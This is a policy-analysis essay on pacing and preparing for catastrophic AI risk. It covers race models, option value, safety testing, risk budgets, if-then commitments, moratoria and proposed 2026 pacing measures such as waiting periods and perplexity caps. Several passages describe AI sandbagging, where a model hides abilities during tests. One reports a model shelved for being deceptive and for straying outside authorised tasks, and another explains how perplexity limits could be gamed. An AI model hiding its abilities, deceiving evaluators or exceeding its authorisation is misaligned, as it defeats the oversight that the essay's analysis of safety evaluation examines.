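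The objection Buterin found most compelling is that there may not be enough time. If AI matches human abilities in three years and becomes superintelligent three years later, nobody can build all the defences first, so people must also slow down the dangerous technology. He suggests making people legally liable for harm that AI causes. The owners of any equipment that an AI hijacks would be liable too, which would give them a reason to secure it. If that isn't enough, he would require industrial AI chips to stop working unless three international bodies approved their use every week. By withholding approval, those bodies could cut the world's computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two. He regards both measures as stopgaps, because in five years a laptop will probably do what takes a supercomputer today.

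A society that used this pause button would stop pursuing the best for a while to prepare for the worst. So if timelines are short, Buterin's version of the advice requires the choice between progress and caution that people hoped to avoid.

Some safety work may increase the danger. Nielsen argues that the methods companies use to make AI models follow instructions and avoid offensive answers also make them more attractive to customers, whose money pays for more powerful models. Suppose a company would have made ten releases, each with a 1% risk of catastrophe, for a total risk of 9.6%. If a safety technique halves the risk of each release but makes the product so popular that the company makes 30 releases instead, the total rises to 14%. Nobody knows whether real safety work has anything like this effect. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI on human feedback, has defended that work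 in an essay that Nielsen calls "thoughtful but unconvincing".

Nielsen also expects the market to fund the wrong mix of preparations. Airlines have cut deaths per passenger by a factor of roughly 50 in 50 years, because passengers notice crashes and avoid unsafe airlines. Companies have much less reason to prevent harm that appears decades later or falls on people who aren't their customers. If he is right, AI companies will invest plenty in safety that helps sell their models, but too little in the defence everyone else needs.

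### Whether protection makes people careless

The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that American car safety rules, which required features such as seat belts, had not reduced road deaths. He thought that drivers who felt safer took more risks, and that extra deaths among pedestrians and others cancelled out the lives saved inside the cars. Economists now call this kind of response the Peltzman effect.

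Later evidence supports a weaker claim. In a study of Munich taxis, observers saw drivers with anti-lock brakes drive more aggressively than drivers without them, and the two groups had about the same number of accidents. The economists Russell Sobel and Todd Nesbit found in 2007 that American racing drivers became more reckless as their cars became safer, but not enough to cancel the benefit. In 2003 Alma Cohen and Liran Einav found that seat belt use saved lives on ordinary American roads, and they found no significant evidence that it encouraged careless driving.

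In the worked example, preparations raise the value of building from 49.5 to 84.5 at a 0.5% risk. They would do more harm than good only if they made the developer so careless that the risk rose above about 3.7%, more than seven times the original figure. But if preparations can't reduce the loss, any carelessness they encourage makes matters worse.

The comparison with cars may also be too reassuring. Drivers have a strong reason to stay careful because they are often injured in their own crashes, whereas other people sometimes bear most of the harm from a company's accident.

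### What imagining the worst does to people

Preparing for a disaster requires people to think about it, and psychologists have tested whether thinking about failure helps or discourages them. Julie Norem and Nancy Cantor studied "defensive pessimists", people who expect to do badly despite a good record and work hard to avoid the failures they imagine. In an experiment published in 1986, students solved anagrams and puzzles. Norem and Cantor told some of the defensive pessimists that their good grades gave them every reason to expect success, and those students did worse than the defensive pessimists who received no encouragement. Imagining failure seems to help some people prepare, but the result may not carry over to dangers that, unlike anagrams, seem out of their control.

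In a much larger experiment, reported in 2024, Madalina Vlasceanu, Kimberly Doell and colleagues tested 11 short interventions about climate change on about 59,000 people in 63 countries. One intervention presented frightening facts about the consequences of warming. It increased people's willingness to share climate information on social media by about 12 percentage points, more than any other intervention. But it reduced the effort they put into a tedious task that earned money for planting trees, and none of the 11 interventions increased that effort. Gloomy messages may therefore spread alarm without getting people to do the dull work that preparation usually involves.

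### Preparing during a race

A developer who has prepared badly may deploy a technology anyway for fear that a rival will deploy it first. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2026) models a race between two players to deploy artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do all the intellectual work people do. Whoever deploys it first pays a cost and wins the whole prize if the system is safe. If it isn't, both players suffer the same loss.

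Suppose the prize is 100, deployment costs 10, and the risk of catastrophe is 5%. The table shows one player's expected result for three sizes of loss.

| | Loss of 1,000 | Loss of 10,000 | Loss of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| This player deploys first | +35 | −415 | −49,915 |
| The rival deploys first | −50 | −500 | −50,000 |
| Nobody deploys | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Going first is better than going second by 85 in every column. The loss falls on both players whoever causes it, so it cancels out when they compare the two positions. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for cases where each player prefers to deploy before the other even though deploying has a negative expected value. With a loss of 10,000, the region covers prizes between about 10.5 and 537. A larger loss widens the region because it raises the prize needed to make deployment worthwhile without changing the advantage of going first.

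The worry that a rival will be less careful makes the race worse. A company that puts its own risk of catastrophe at 5% and its rival's at 6% has an extra reason to go first, because it thinks doing so lowers the risk by one percentage point. If the loss from a catastrophe is 10,000 and the prize is 100, that reduction is worth as much as the prize. Each company can believe it is the safer one, in which case concern about safety makes both move faster.

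The model assumes that if one player waits, the other will deploy. Tan contrasts it with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which both players can decide to hold back before the race begins, and restraint becomes stable once the danger outweighs the advantage of going first. Tan responds that the race has already started.

The disagreement depends on how likely a rival is to wait. Suppose that when one player holds back, there is some chance that the other does too and nobody deploys. With a loss of 10,000, holding back is better if that chance is above 17%, and with a loss of 1,000,000 the threshold falls to 0.17%. The size of the catastrophe therefore does deter people as long as the other side might hold back too. Inspections that show each side that the other has stopped could matter more than new warnings about how bad the disaster would be.

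Tan proposes two other remedies. A regulator could make the first player put up a deposit that it would forfeit if it deployed without an independent safety certificate. The deposit would have to be twice the loss to remove the suicide region completely, which Tan admits is impossible for a global catastrophe, though it might work for smaller ones. The players could also agree in advance to share the prize. In the example with a loss of 10,000, the loser would need about 49.5% of the prize, and someone would have to enforce the agreement against a winner who had just become extremely powerful.

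Tan also predicts that a limited AI disaster would not slow the race, because the winner would still take everything. The history of nuclear testing gives some reason to doubt this. After the Castle Bravo test, the physicist Joseph Rotblat published evidence that its fallout caused harm the American government had denied. He later helped found the Pugwash conferences, which Nielsen credits with helping to bring about the nuclear treaties. But the 1963 treaty allowed underground tests, and the Soviet arsenal kept growing for more than 20 years.

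Defences that limit the damage have one great advantage in a race: they work without the rivals' agreement. Cutting the loss from 10,000 to 1,000 does not weaken the incentive to go first, but it reduces the expected loss of the player who comes second from 500 to 50. Against extinction, the only useful preparations are those that make a system less likely to fail or a rival more likely to wait.

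## Rules that tie caution to evidence

The developer in the worked example had to decide at once whether to build, but a developer can often wait, or pay to find out how dangerous the technology is, before deciding. Economists use the term "option value" for what people gain by keeping a choice open until they know more.

Suppose that the chance of catastrophe is either 0.2% or 20%, and that the two are equally likely. The average is 10.1%, so building now has an expected value of 100 − 10,100 × 0.101, or about −920. Never building is worth 0. Now suppose that a perfect test, which costs 5, shows which figure is right. Half the time the answer is 0.2%, and building is then worth 79.8. The other half of the time the developer stops and gets nothing. The expected value of testing first is therefore

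½ × 79.8 + ½ × 0 − 5 ≈ +35

The test turns a terrible bet into a good one without making the technology any safer.

Real tests make mistakes. Let *f* be the chance that the test passes a system whose risk is really 20%. Building such a system has an expected value of −1,920, so the value of testing first becomes

34.9 − ½ × 1,920 × *f*

This reaches zero when *f* is about 3.6%. Wrongly failing a safer system matters much less. A test that never passed a dangerous system could fail 87% of the safer ones and still be worth running. But a developer who relied on a test that was right 95% of the time for both kinds of system would lose about 15 on average.

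### What waiting is worth

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that the chance to learn strengthens the case for delaying an irreversible step. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* illustrates this with a forest. The owner can preserve it this year and still clear it next year, but cannot undo the clearing. Preserving the forest for good will turn out to be worth either 320 or 60, depending partly on what scientists find in it. Preserving it now and clearing it next year is worth 140. If the two values are equally likely, committing now to preserve the forest forever is worth 190 on average. Waiting to learn its value before deciding is worth 230, because the owner can clear the forest if preserving it would be worth only 60.

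Waiting has this extra value only if the owner will learn something, so delay gains nothing when, as the OECD notes, nobody can resolve the uncertainty. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, notes that Arrow and Fisher also assumed that the information would arrive whether or not development went ahead. That assumption is reasonable for a forest, which biologists can study while it stands, but less so for a new technology, because engineers learn much of what they know by building things, as Wildavsky argued. If people can learn only by building, option value favours a small trial over waiting, provided that the trial can't cause the catastrophe.

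Delay can also do irreversible harm. In climate policy, money spent on cutting emissions may be impossible to recover, but waiting to cut them may permanently destabilize the climate.

Few researchers have measured option value in practice. A study of forests in Costa Rica found that option value justified more conservation but mattered much less than ordinary questions about what the forests were worth. In a survey of 158 people about cleaning up Clear Lake in Iowa, the compensation respondents wanted for giving up a year in which they could learn more was over 75% of what they would pay for cleaner water.

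Sunstein's *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) turned option value into a rule for regulators. When a harm is irreversible and regulators don't know how large or likely it is, they should pay for the ability to prevent it later. In July 2026, over 1,000 employees of leading AI companies made a similar request in an open letter, which urged the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *How to pace the US frontier*). Governments could build such tools without first deciding whether to use them.

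### When expecting to learn is a reason for less caution

People who expect science to improve may also have a reason to be less careful today. In *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) studied a product that may turn out to be toxic, with harm that depends on total use over two periods. Between the periods, scientists learn more about the danger. The economists asked whether a society that expects this research should use less of the product in the first period than one that expects to learn nothing.

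A society that will know more later can adjust its behaviour to the facts, so it expects to be better off and has less reason to make sacrifices now. But it may also get very bad news and have to cut back sharply, and a prudent society prepares for that by using less now.

For the utility functions that economists most often use, the balance depends on how much more an extra dollar is worth to people whose consumption has halved. If it is worth less than twice as much, the prospect of better science is a reason to use less of the product now. If it is worth more than twice as much, the prospect is a reason to use more. The general condition for caution is

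*P* > 2*A*

where *A* measures aversion to risk and *P* measures prudence, the tendency to save more when the future becomes more uncertain. In one simulation, where halving consumption made a dollar about 1.4 times as valuable, good information reduced first-period use from 10 to 4.

Many economists assume that the dollar becomes four times as valuable, as in the discussion of Weitzman's theorem. On that assumption, the prospect of better science justifies using more of a suspect product today, at least when people can undo the damage. Gollier and colleagues then added the condition that people cannot remove the toxic stock faster than it decays. This gives society a separate reason for restraint, since using less now leaves more choices later. In the simulation, use fell from 10 to less than 2. With the fourfold assumption, the two effects opposed each other, and the result was ambiguous.

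*Option Value and Precaution*, a later survey by Gollier and Treich, concludes that the case for precaution based on learning has "a weak economic basis". This conclusion fits pollutants better than extinction. The reason for using more of a suspect product now is that people can cut back later if they learn it is harmful, which they can't do if the first large mistake kills them.

### Launching as the test results come in

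Bostrom's models described earlier assume that a developer knows how dangerous a system is and how quickly safety research will improve it. In another model, Bostrom drops the first assumption. When the system is ready, its risk of killing everyone is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%. Safety work then reduces the risk, quickly at first and then more slowly. Each time the risk has fallen by another fifth, the developer runs a test, which the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk.

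These tests are weak because a system with a 20% risk still passes four times out of five. The results separate terrible systems from tolerable ones but rarely distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% risk. They are still informative to someone who starts out knowing so little. The average risk is 50% before any test. Leaving aside the effect of the safety work, one pass lowers it to about 20%, three passes in a row lower it to about 9%, and one failure at the start raises it to about 80%.

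Under the best plan in this model, the developer launches early after a run of passed tests and keeps working after failures. In most of Bostrom's scenarios the average delay is short, and a system that starts out fairly safe usually launches within a year or two. Testing sometimes shortens the wait and sometimes reduces the risk at launch. Bostrom adds that tests have value only if the people in charge are willing to let the results change their decision.

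Tests this weak are useful to Bostrom's developer, who will accept a large risk for the sake of people who would otherwise die. They would be nearly useless to the developer in the worked example, who needs an average risk below about 1%. If the risk is initially equally likely to be 0.2% or 20%, that developer would need 15 passes in a row. At 5 per test, those tests would use up nearly all of the expected benefit of the safer system.

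Tests of real AI systems have problems that Bostrom's model leaves out. Häggström argues that no finite number of tests can cover every situation a system will meet after release, and that users have kept discovering new abilities in leading systems for months afterwards. A capable system might also recognise that it is being tested and hide what it can do, which researchers call sandbagging. Developers can then trust the results only if they already know that the system isn't deceiving them. Häggström calls the procedure largely circular and "strictly speaking, useless".

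A failed test is still informative. If a model shows a dangerous ability despite having a reason to hide it, the developer learns that the ability exists. But a pass is evidence of safety only if the developer assumes the model isn't hiding the ability, and a company needs passes before a release.

Running more tests helps if they miss dangerous systems for unrelated reasons. In the worked example, two such tests that each miss 17% of dangerous systems would together miss about 3%, which is low enough to justify paying for both. But a system that passes the first test because it recognises that it is being tested will probably pass the second for the same reason.

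### A risk limit that can be spent only once

In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, Aaronson says he might accept an existential risk of up to 2%, his Faust parameter, if AI would settle the deepest questions people have asked. Some readers mistook this for a forecast. When the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz asked about it, Aaronson separately estimated a chance of about 2% that the race to build generative AI would play a central part in human extinction. He thought the race at least about as likely to play a central part in saving humanity, and favoured proceeding "with extreme caution".

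Aaronson, who was working on safety at OpenAI at the time, had therefore forecast a risk from AI equal to the most he would accept, 2%. If the true figure were 3%, AI development would exceed his limit, and nobody can distinguish a 2% risk of extinction from a 3% one. The first reader to comment asked how extreme caution differed from regular caution. Setting a maximum acceptable risk doesn't answer that question, because it doesn't specify how a developer should reduce a risk that is already below the maximum.

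If companies applied the 2% limit separately to each release, as Häggström fears, the chance of surviving 35 independent releases at that limit would be 0.98³⁵, or about 49%. Keeping the total risk within 2% would limit each release to a risk of about 0.058%, or one in 1,700.

A cumulative budget of this kind has to be fixed in advance. After a safe release, the risk is in the past, and a company can argue that it should get its 2% back. If regulators accept that argument every time, the budget no longer limits cumulative risk.

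Like the pesticide regulator, they would have to divide the budget without knowing how many releases will follow. One solution is to allow half of what remains each time, so that the first release gets 1%, the second 0.5%, and so on. The total can never exceed 2%, but the tenth release would be allowed only about one in 51,000. If companies shared the budget, each would have a reason to release before its rivals had used most of it.

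The total also depends on whether the releases share the same danger. If 2% is the chance that a safety method used in all 35 doesn't work, the total risk could be close to 2%, because the method either works or it doesn't. If each release instead brings its own new danger, the total is 51%. A regulator who wrongly assumed independence might therefore be much too strict, while one who wrongly assumed a shared danger might allow a series of releases that humanity would probably not survive.

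Forecasts of extinction are too unreliable for anyone to measure the risk of one release to within 0.05 percentage points. Companies and regulators therefore set limits on things they can measure, such as a model's abilities or the computing power used to train it, and have to assume that these reliably indicate the danger.

### How much warning each policy needs

In January 2025, nearly 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio published the first full International AI Safety Report, which described an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act on limited evidence may adopt measures that turn out to be useless or unnecessary, but if they wait for stronger evidence, it may arrive too late, especially if AI abilities improve in sudden leaps. Policies that tie caution to evidence differ in how much advance warning they need.

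Robust decision making, which Robert Lempert and colleagues developed at RAND, is for people who can't agree on probabilities. Analysts use a computer model to test a proposed plan under hundreds or thousands of combinations of assumptions. They look for the conditions in which it does badly, change the plan to cope with them, and repeat. The aim is a plan that does acceptably well in a wide range of futures, even if it is not the best for any one of them.

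The options from the previous section allow a small version, where preparations cost 10 and cut the loss from 10,000 to 1,000. The table shows how far each option's expected value falls below that of the best option.

| Chance of catastrophe | Build unprepared | Build prepared | Do not build |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0 | 1 | 90 |
| 1% | 80 | 0 | 79 |
| 5% | 440 | 0 | 35 |
| 20% | 1,920 | 130 | 0 |

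Building with preparations is the best or nearly the best choice at every risk up to 5%, so people who disagree about the risk within that range can still agree on what to do. At 20% it is a serious mistake. If analysts consider every risk from 0.1% to about 16%, building with preparations has the smallest worst-case shortfall, but not building does if the range extends higher. The method doesn't require a single probability, but someone still has to choose the top of the range, which is what optimists and pessimists about AI disagree about most.

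Narayanan and Kapoor also favour policies that suit a range of risk estimates. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they add that such policies should help on balance "even if the risk is negligible", and that governments should make policymaking more responsive to new evidence. In their 2025 essay on AI as a normal technology, they call the general aim resilience. Their examples include better reporting of AI incidents, protection for whistleblowers and stronger defences against cyberattacks.

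One reader of the 2024 essay asked whether the policies should also help if the risk is high. They should, though this requirement is harder to meet. Incident reports are useful whether AI is slightly or very dangerous, as long as the early incidents are small enough to survive. Resilience needs little specific warning because the defences are already in place, but it assumes that people will be able to recover from the harm.

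If-then commitments rely more heavily on warning signs. A company promises to have certain safeguards in place if a model reaches some dangerous level of ability, and to delay development or release if the safeguards aren't ready. Anthropic published one of the first such policies in 2023. OpenAI's first version, which Häggström describes, rated each model from low to critical in four areas: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and the ability to act autonomously. The highest of the four ratings determined what the company could do with the model.

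These commitments impose little burden if the danger never appears, so people with very different forecasts can support them. But they work only if tests reveal the dangerous ability early enough. A company that sets its alarm at half the dangerous level has six months to prepare its safeguards if abilities double every six months, but only two months if they double every two. Sandbagging could remove the warning altogether. Häggström notes that an updated version of OpenAI's framework listed sandbagging among the abilities the company did not yet test for.

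A moratorium that stays in force until someone shows that the technology is safe does not depend on warning signs once it has begun. In late 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably". *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that would impose such a ban, possibly for decades.

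The draft treaty would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²². DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, used about four times the upper limit. Scher and colleagues chose a cautious figure because nobody knows how much computing power would produce a dangerous system. The treaty would also restrict research on better algorithms, which would otherwise allow more capable models within the same limit. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep the chips in a monitored facility.

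Scher and colleagues of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute admit that their proposed treaty would give up some of AI's benefits, impose costs on industry and create some risk of authoritarian abuse. They consider even a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable. They estimate that an American halt would gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a halt by the United States and China alone would gain perhaps a couple of years before someone else caught up.

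A moratorium on superintelligence that lasts until safety is established can end only if researchers can establish it without building a superintelligence. If most of what they need to know comes from studying a finished system, as Bostrom expects, the evidence needed to end the ban may never arrive. The ban needs no warning once it exists, but governments may not agree to one without an alarming event. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will is missing. Bostrom adds that if governments pause too early and the pause seems to achieve nothing, they may be less willing to pause again when it matters. Progress in chips and algorithms during a pause could also cause a sudden jump in AI abilities when the pause ends.

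A moratorium may also become unenforceable while governments wait for better evidence. Inspectors can find AI chips now because the chips are expensive, specialised and made by few companies. If cheaper hardware or better algorithms make dangerous training possible on ordinary computers, a later government with much stronger evidence might be unable to enforce a ban. This is a good reason to start tracking chips now, even for someone who thinks a moratorium would currently be a mistake.

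### Measures from 2026

Safety test results led OpenAI to drop the planned October 2026 release of GPT-6.1 Astra, Reuters reported that September in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests. According to the *Wall Street Journal*, it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

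An if-then commitment requires a company to stop after a failed test. If a later version passes, the pass may be luck. If a dangerous model has a 3.6% chance of passing a test by luck, and the company tries ten slightly different versions, the chance that at least one passes is about 31%. This may not be what happened at OpenAI, but the possibility is a reason for companies to report how many versions they tested.

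Anthropic delayed training before any test had failed. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes an announcement in which Amodei said the company had put off pretraining its next model from November to January, mainly to improve the security of the model's weights and the quality of its alignment. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay, and called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

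Amodei calls his proposed wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model helps to develop the next one "a control rod that limits the speed of the AI automation loop". Anthropic has committed itself to 14 days. Several researchers have estimated how much time such measures would gain:

| Measure | Estimated delay | What it delays |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks | 2 to 3 days (median) | Dangerous capabilities |
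| A 14-day wait before using new models for research | 37 days | Superintelligence |
| A 60-day wait | 126 days | Superintelligence |
| A 15% cap on computing power for capabilities research | About a year | An intelligence explosion |

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, made the first estimate in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026). *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* gives the figures for the waits, which Gould and Bostock (2026) calculated using the same group's model of AI progress. They explain that a wait achieves so little because research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the new one. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives the last estimate, for a cap that starts in January 2027, under which independent auditors would check how companies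 used their computers.

The figures are not strictly comparable, because they measure delays to different things. They also depend on assumptions about how soon AI will speed up its own development, and most come from people who want a much longer slowdown. But even if the true delays were several times as long, the first would still be only days or weeks.

How much a delay reduces the danger depends on what researchers do with the extra time. If the risk is 10% and safety research halves it every year, a delay of 126 days would lower it to about 7.9%, and a delay of three days to about 9.9%. If research removes only a tenth of the risk each year, 126 days would lower it to about 9.6%. Amodei argued that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but Gould and Bostock think his proposals would not gain that much time.

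Anthropic's delay may do more good by sending a signal to rivals than by providing extra time. Gollier and Treich (2003) argued that precautionary policies are unlikely to emerge in a competitive economy. A company that accepts a real cost gives its rivals some evidence that it would keep an agreement, and rivals who expect restraint have less reason to race.

Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The United States is not nearly that far ahead of China, so he thinks such a long slowdown would probably require international coordination. He recommends pausing AI research as soon as possible and trying hard to negotiate a deal. If the Chinese government proved determined to race regardless, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing. His approach ties caution to evidence about a rival's intentions as well as evidence about the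 technology.

OpenAI has proposed limits on capability itself. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman suggested on 30 November that companies agree on how far AI may exceed human ability, and that passing each limit should require proof of adequate safeguards. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested measuring ability partly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. For a text of *N* words,

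perplexity = exp[−(1/*N*) × (ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*_N)]

where each *p* is the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next. (In practice, models predict pieces of words.) A model that gives every correct word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and a better model has a lower one. The part in brackets is the average logarithmic score used to judge forecasters, with the sign reversed.

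Perplexity is a precise number that improves as models learn, so it is harder to argue about than a company's written case that its model is safe. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, list four weaknesses that Pachocki acknowledged: perplexity is difficult to compare across companies, it is not tied to any particular dangerous ability, it does not measure progress made after pretraining, and nobody knows how low it can go.

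Larsen and colleagues add that companies could cheat by making a model give almost no probability to words containing, for example, the letter Z. The model could still be extremely capable without using that letter, but each such word in the test would add a large penalty, making the model look much weaker than it was. They think the proposal is good, but not as good as other ways of slowing progress.

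Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, made some of the same objections on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also warned that a limit on it would push companies to use more reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for good results. A company could then stay within the limit while its models became more capable. Kaplan nevertheless published Anthropic's own perplexity figures and offered to work with OpenAI on the problem.
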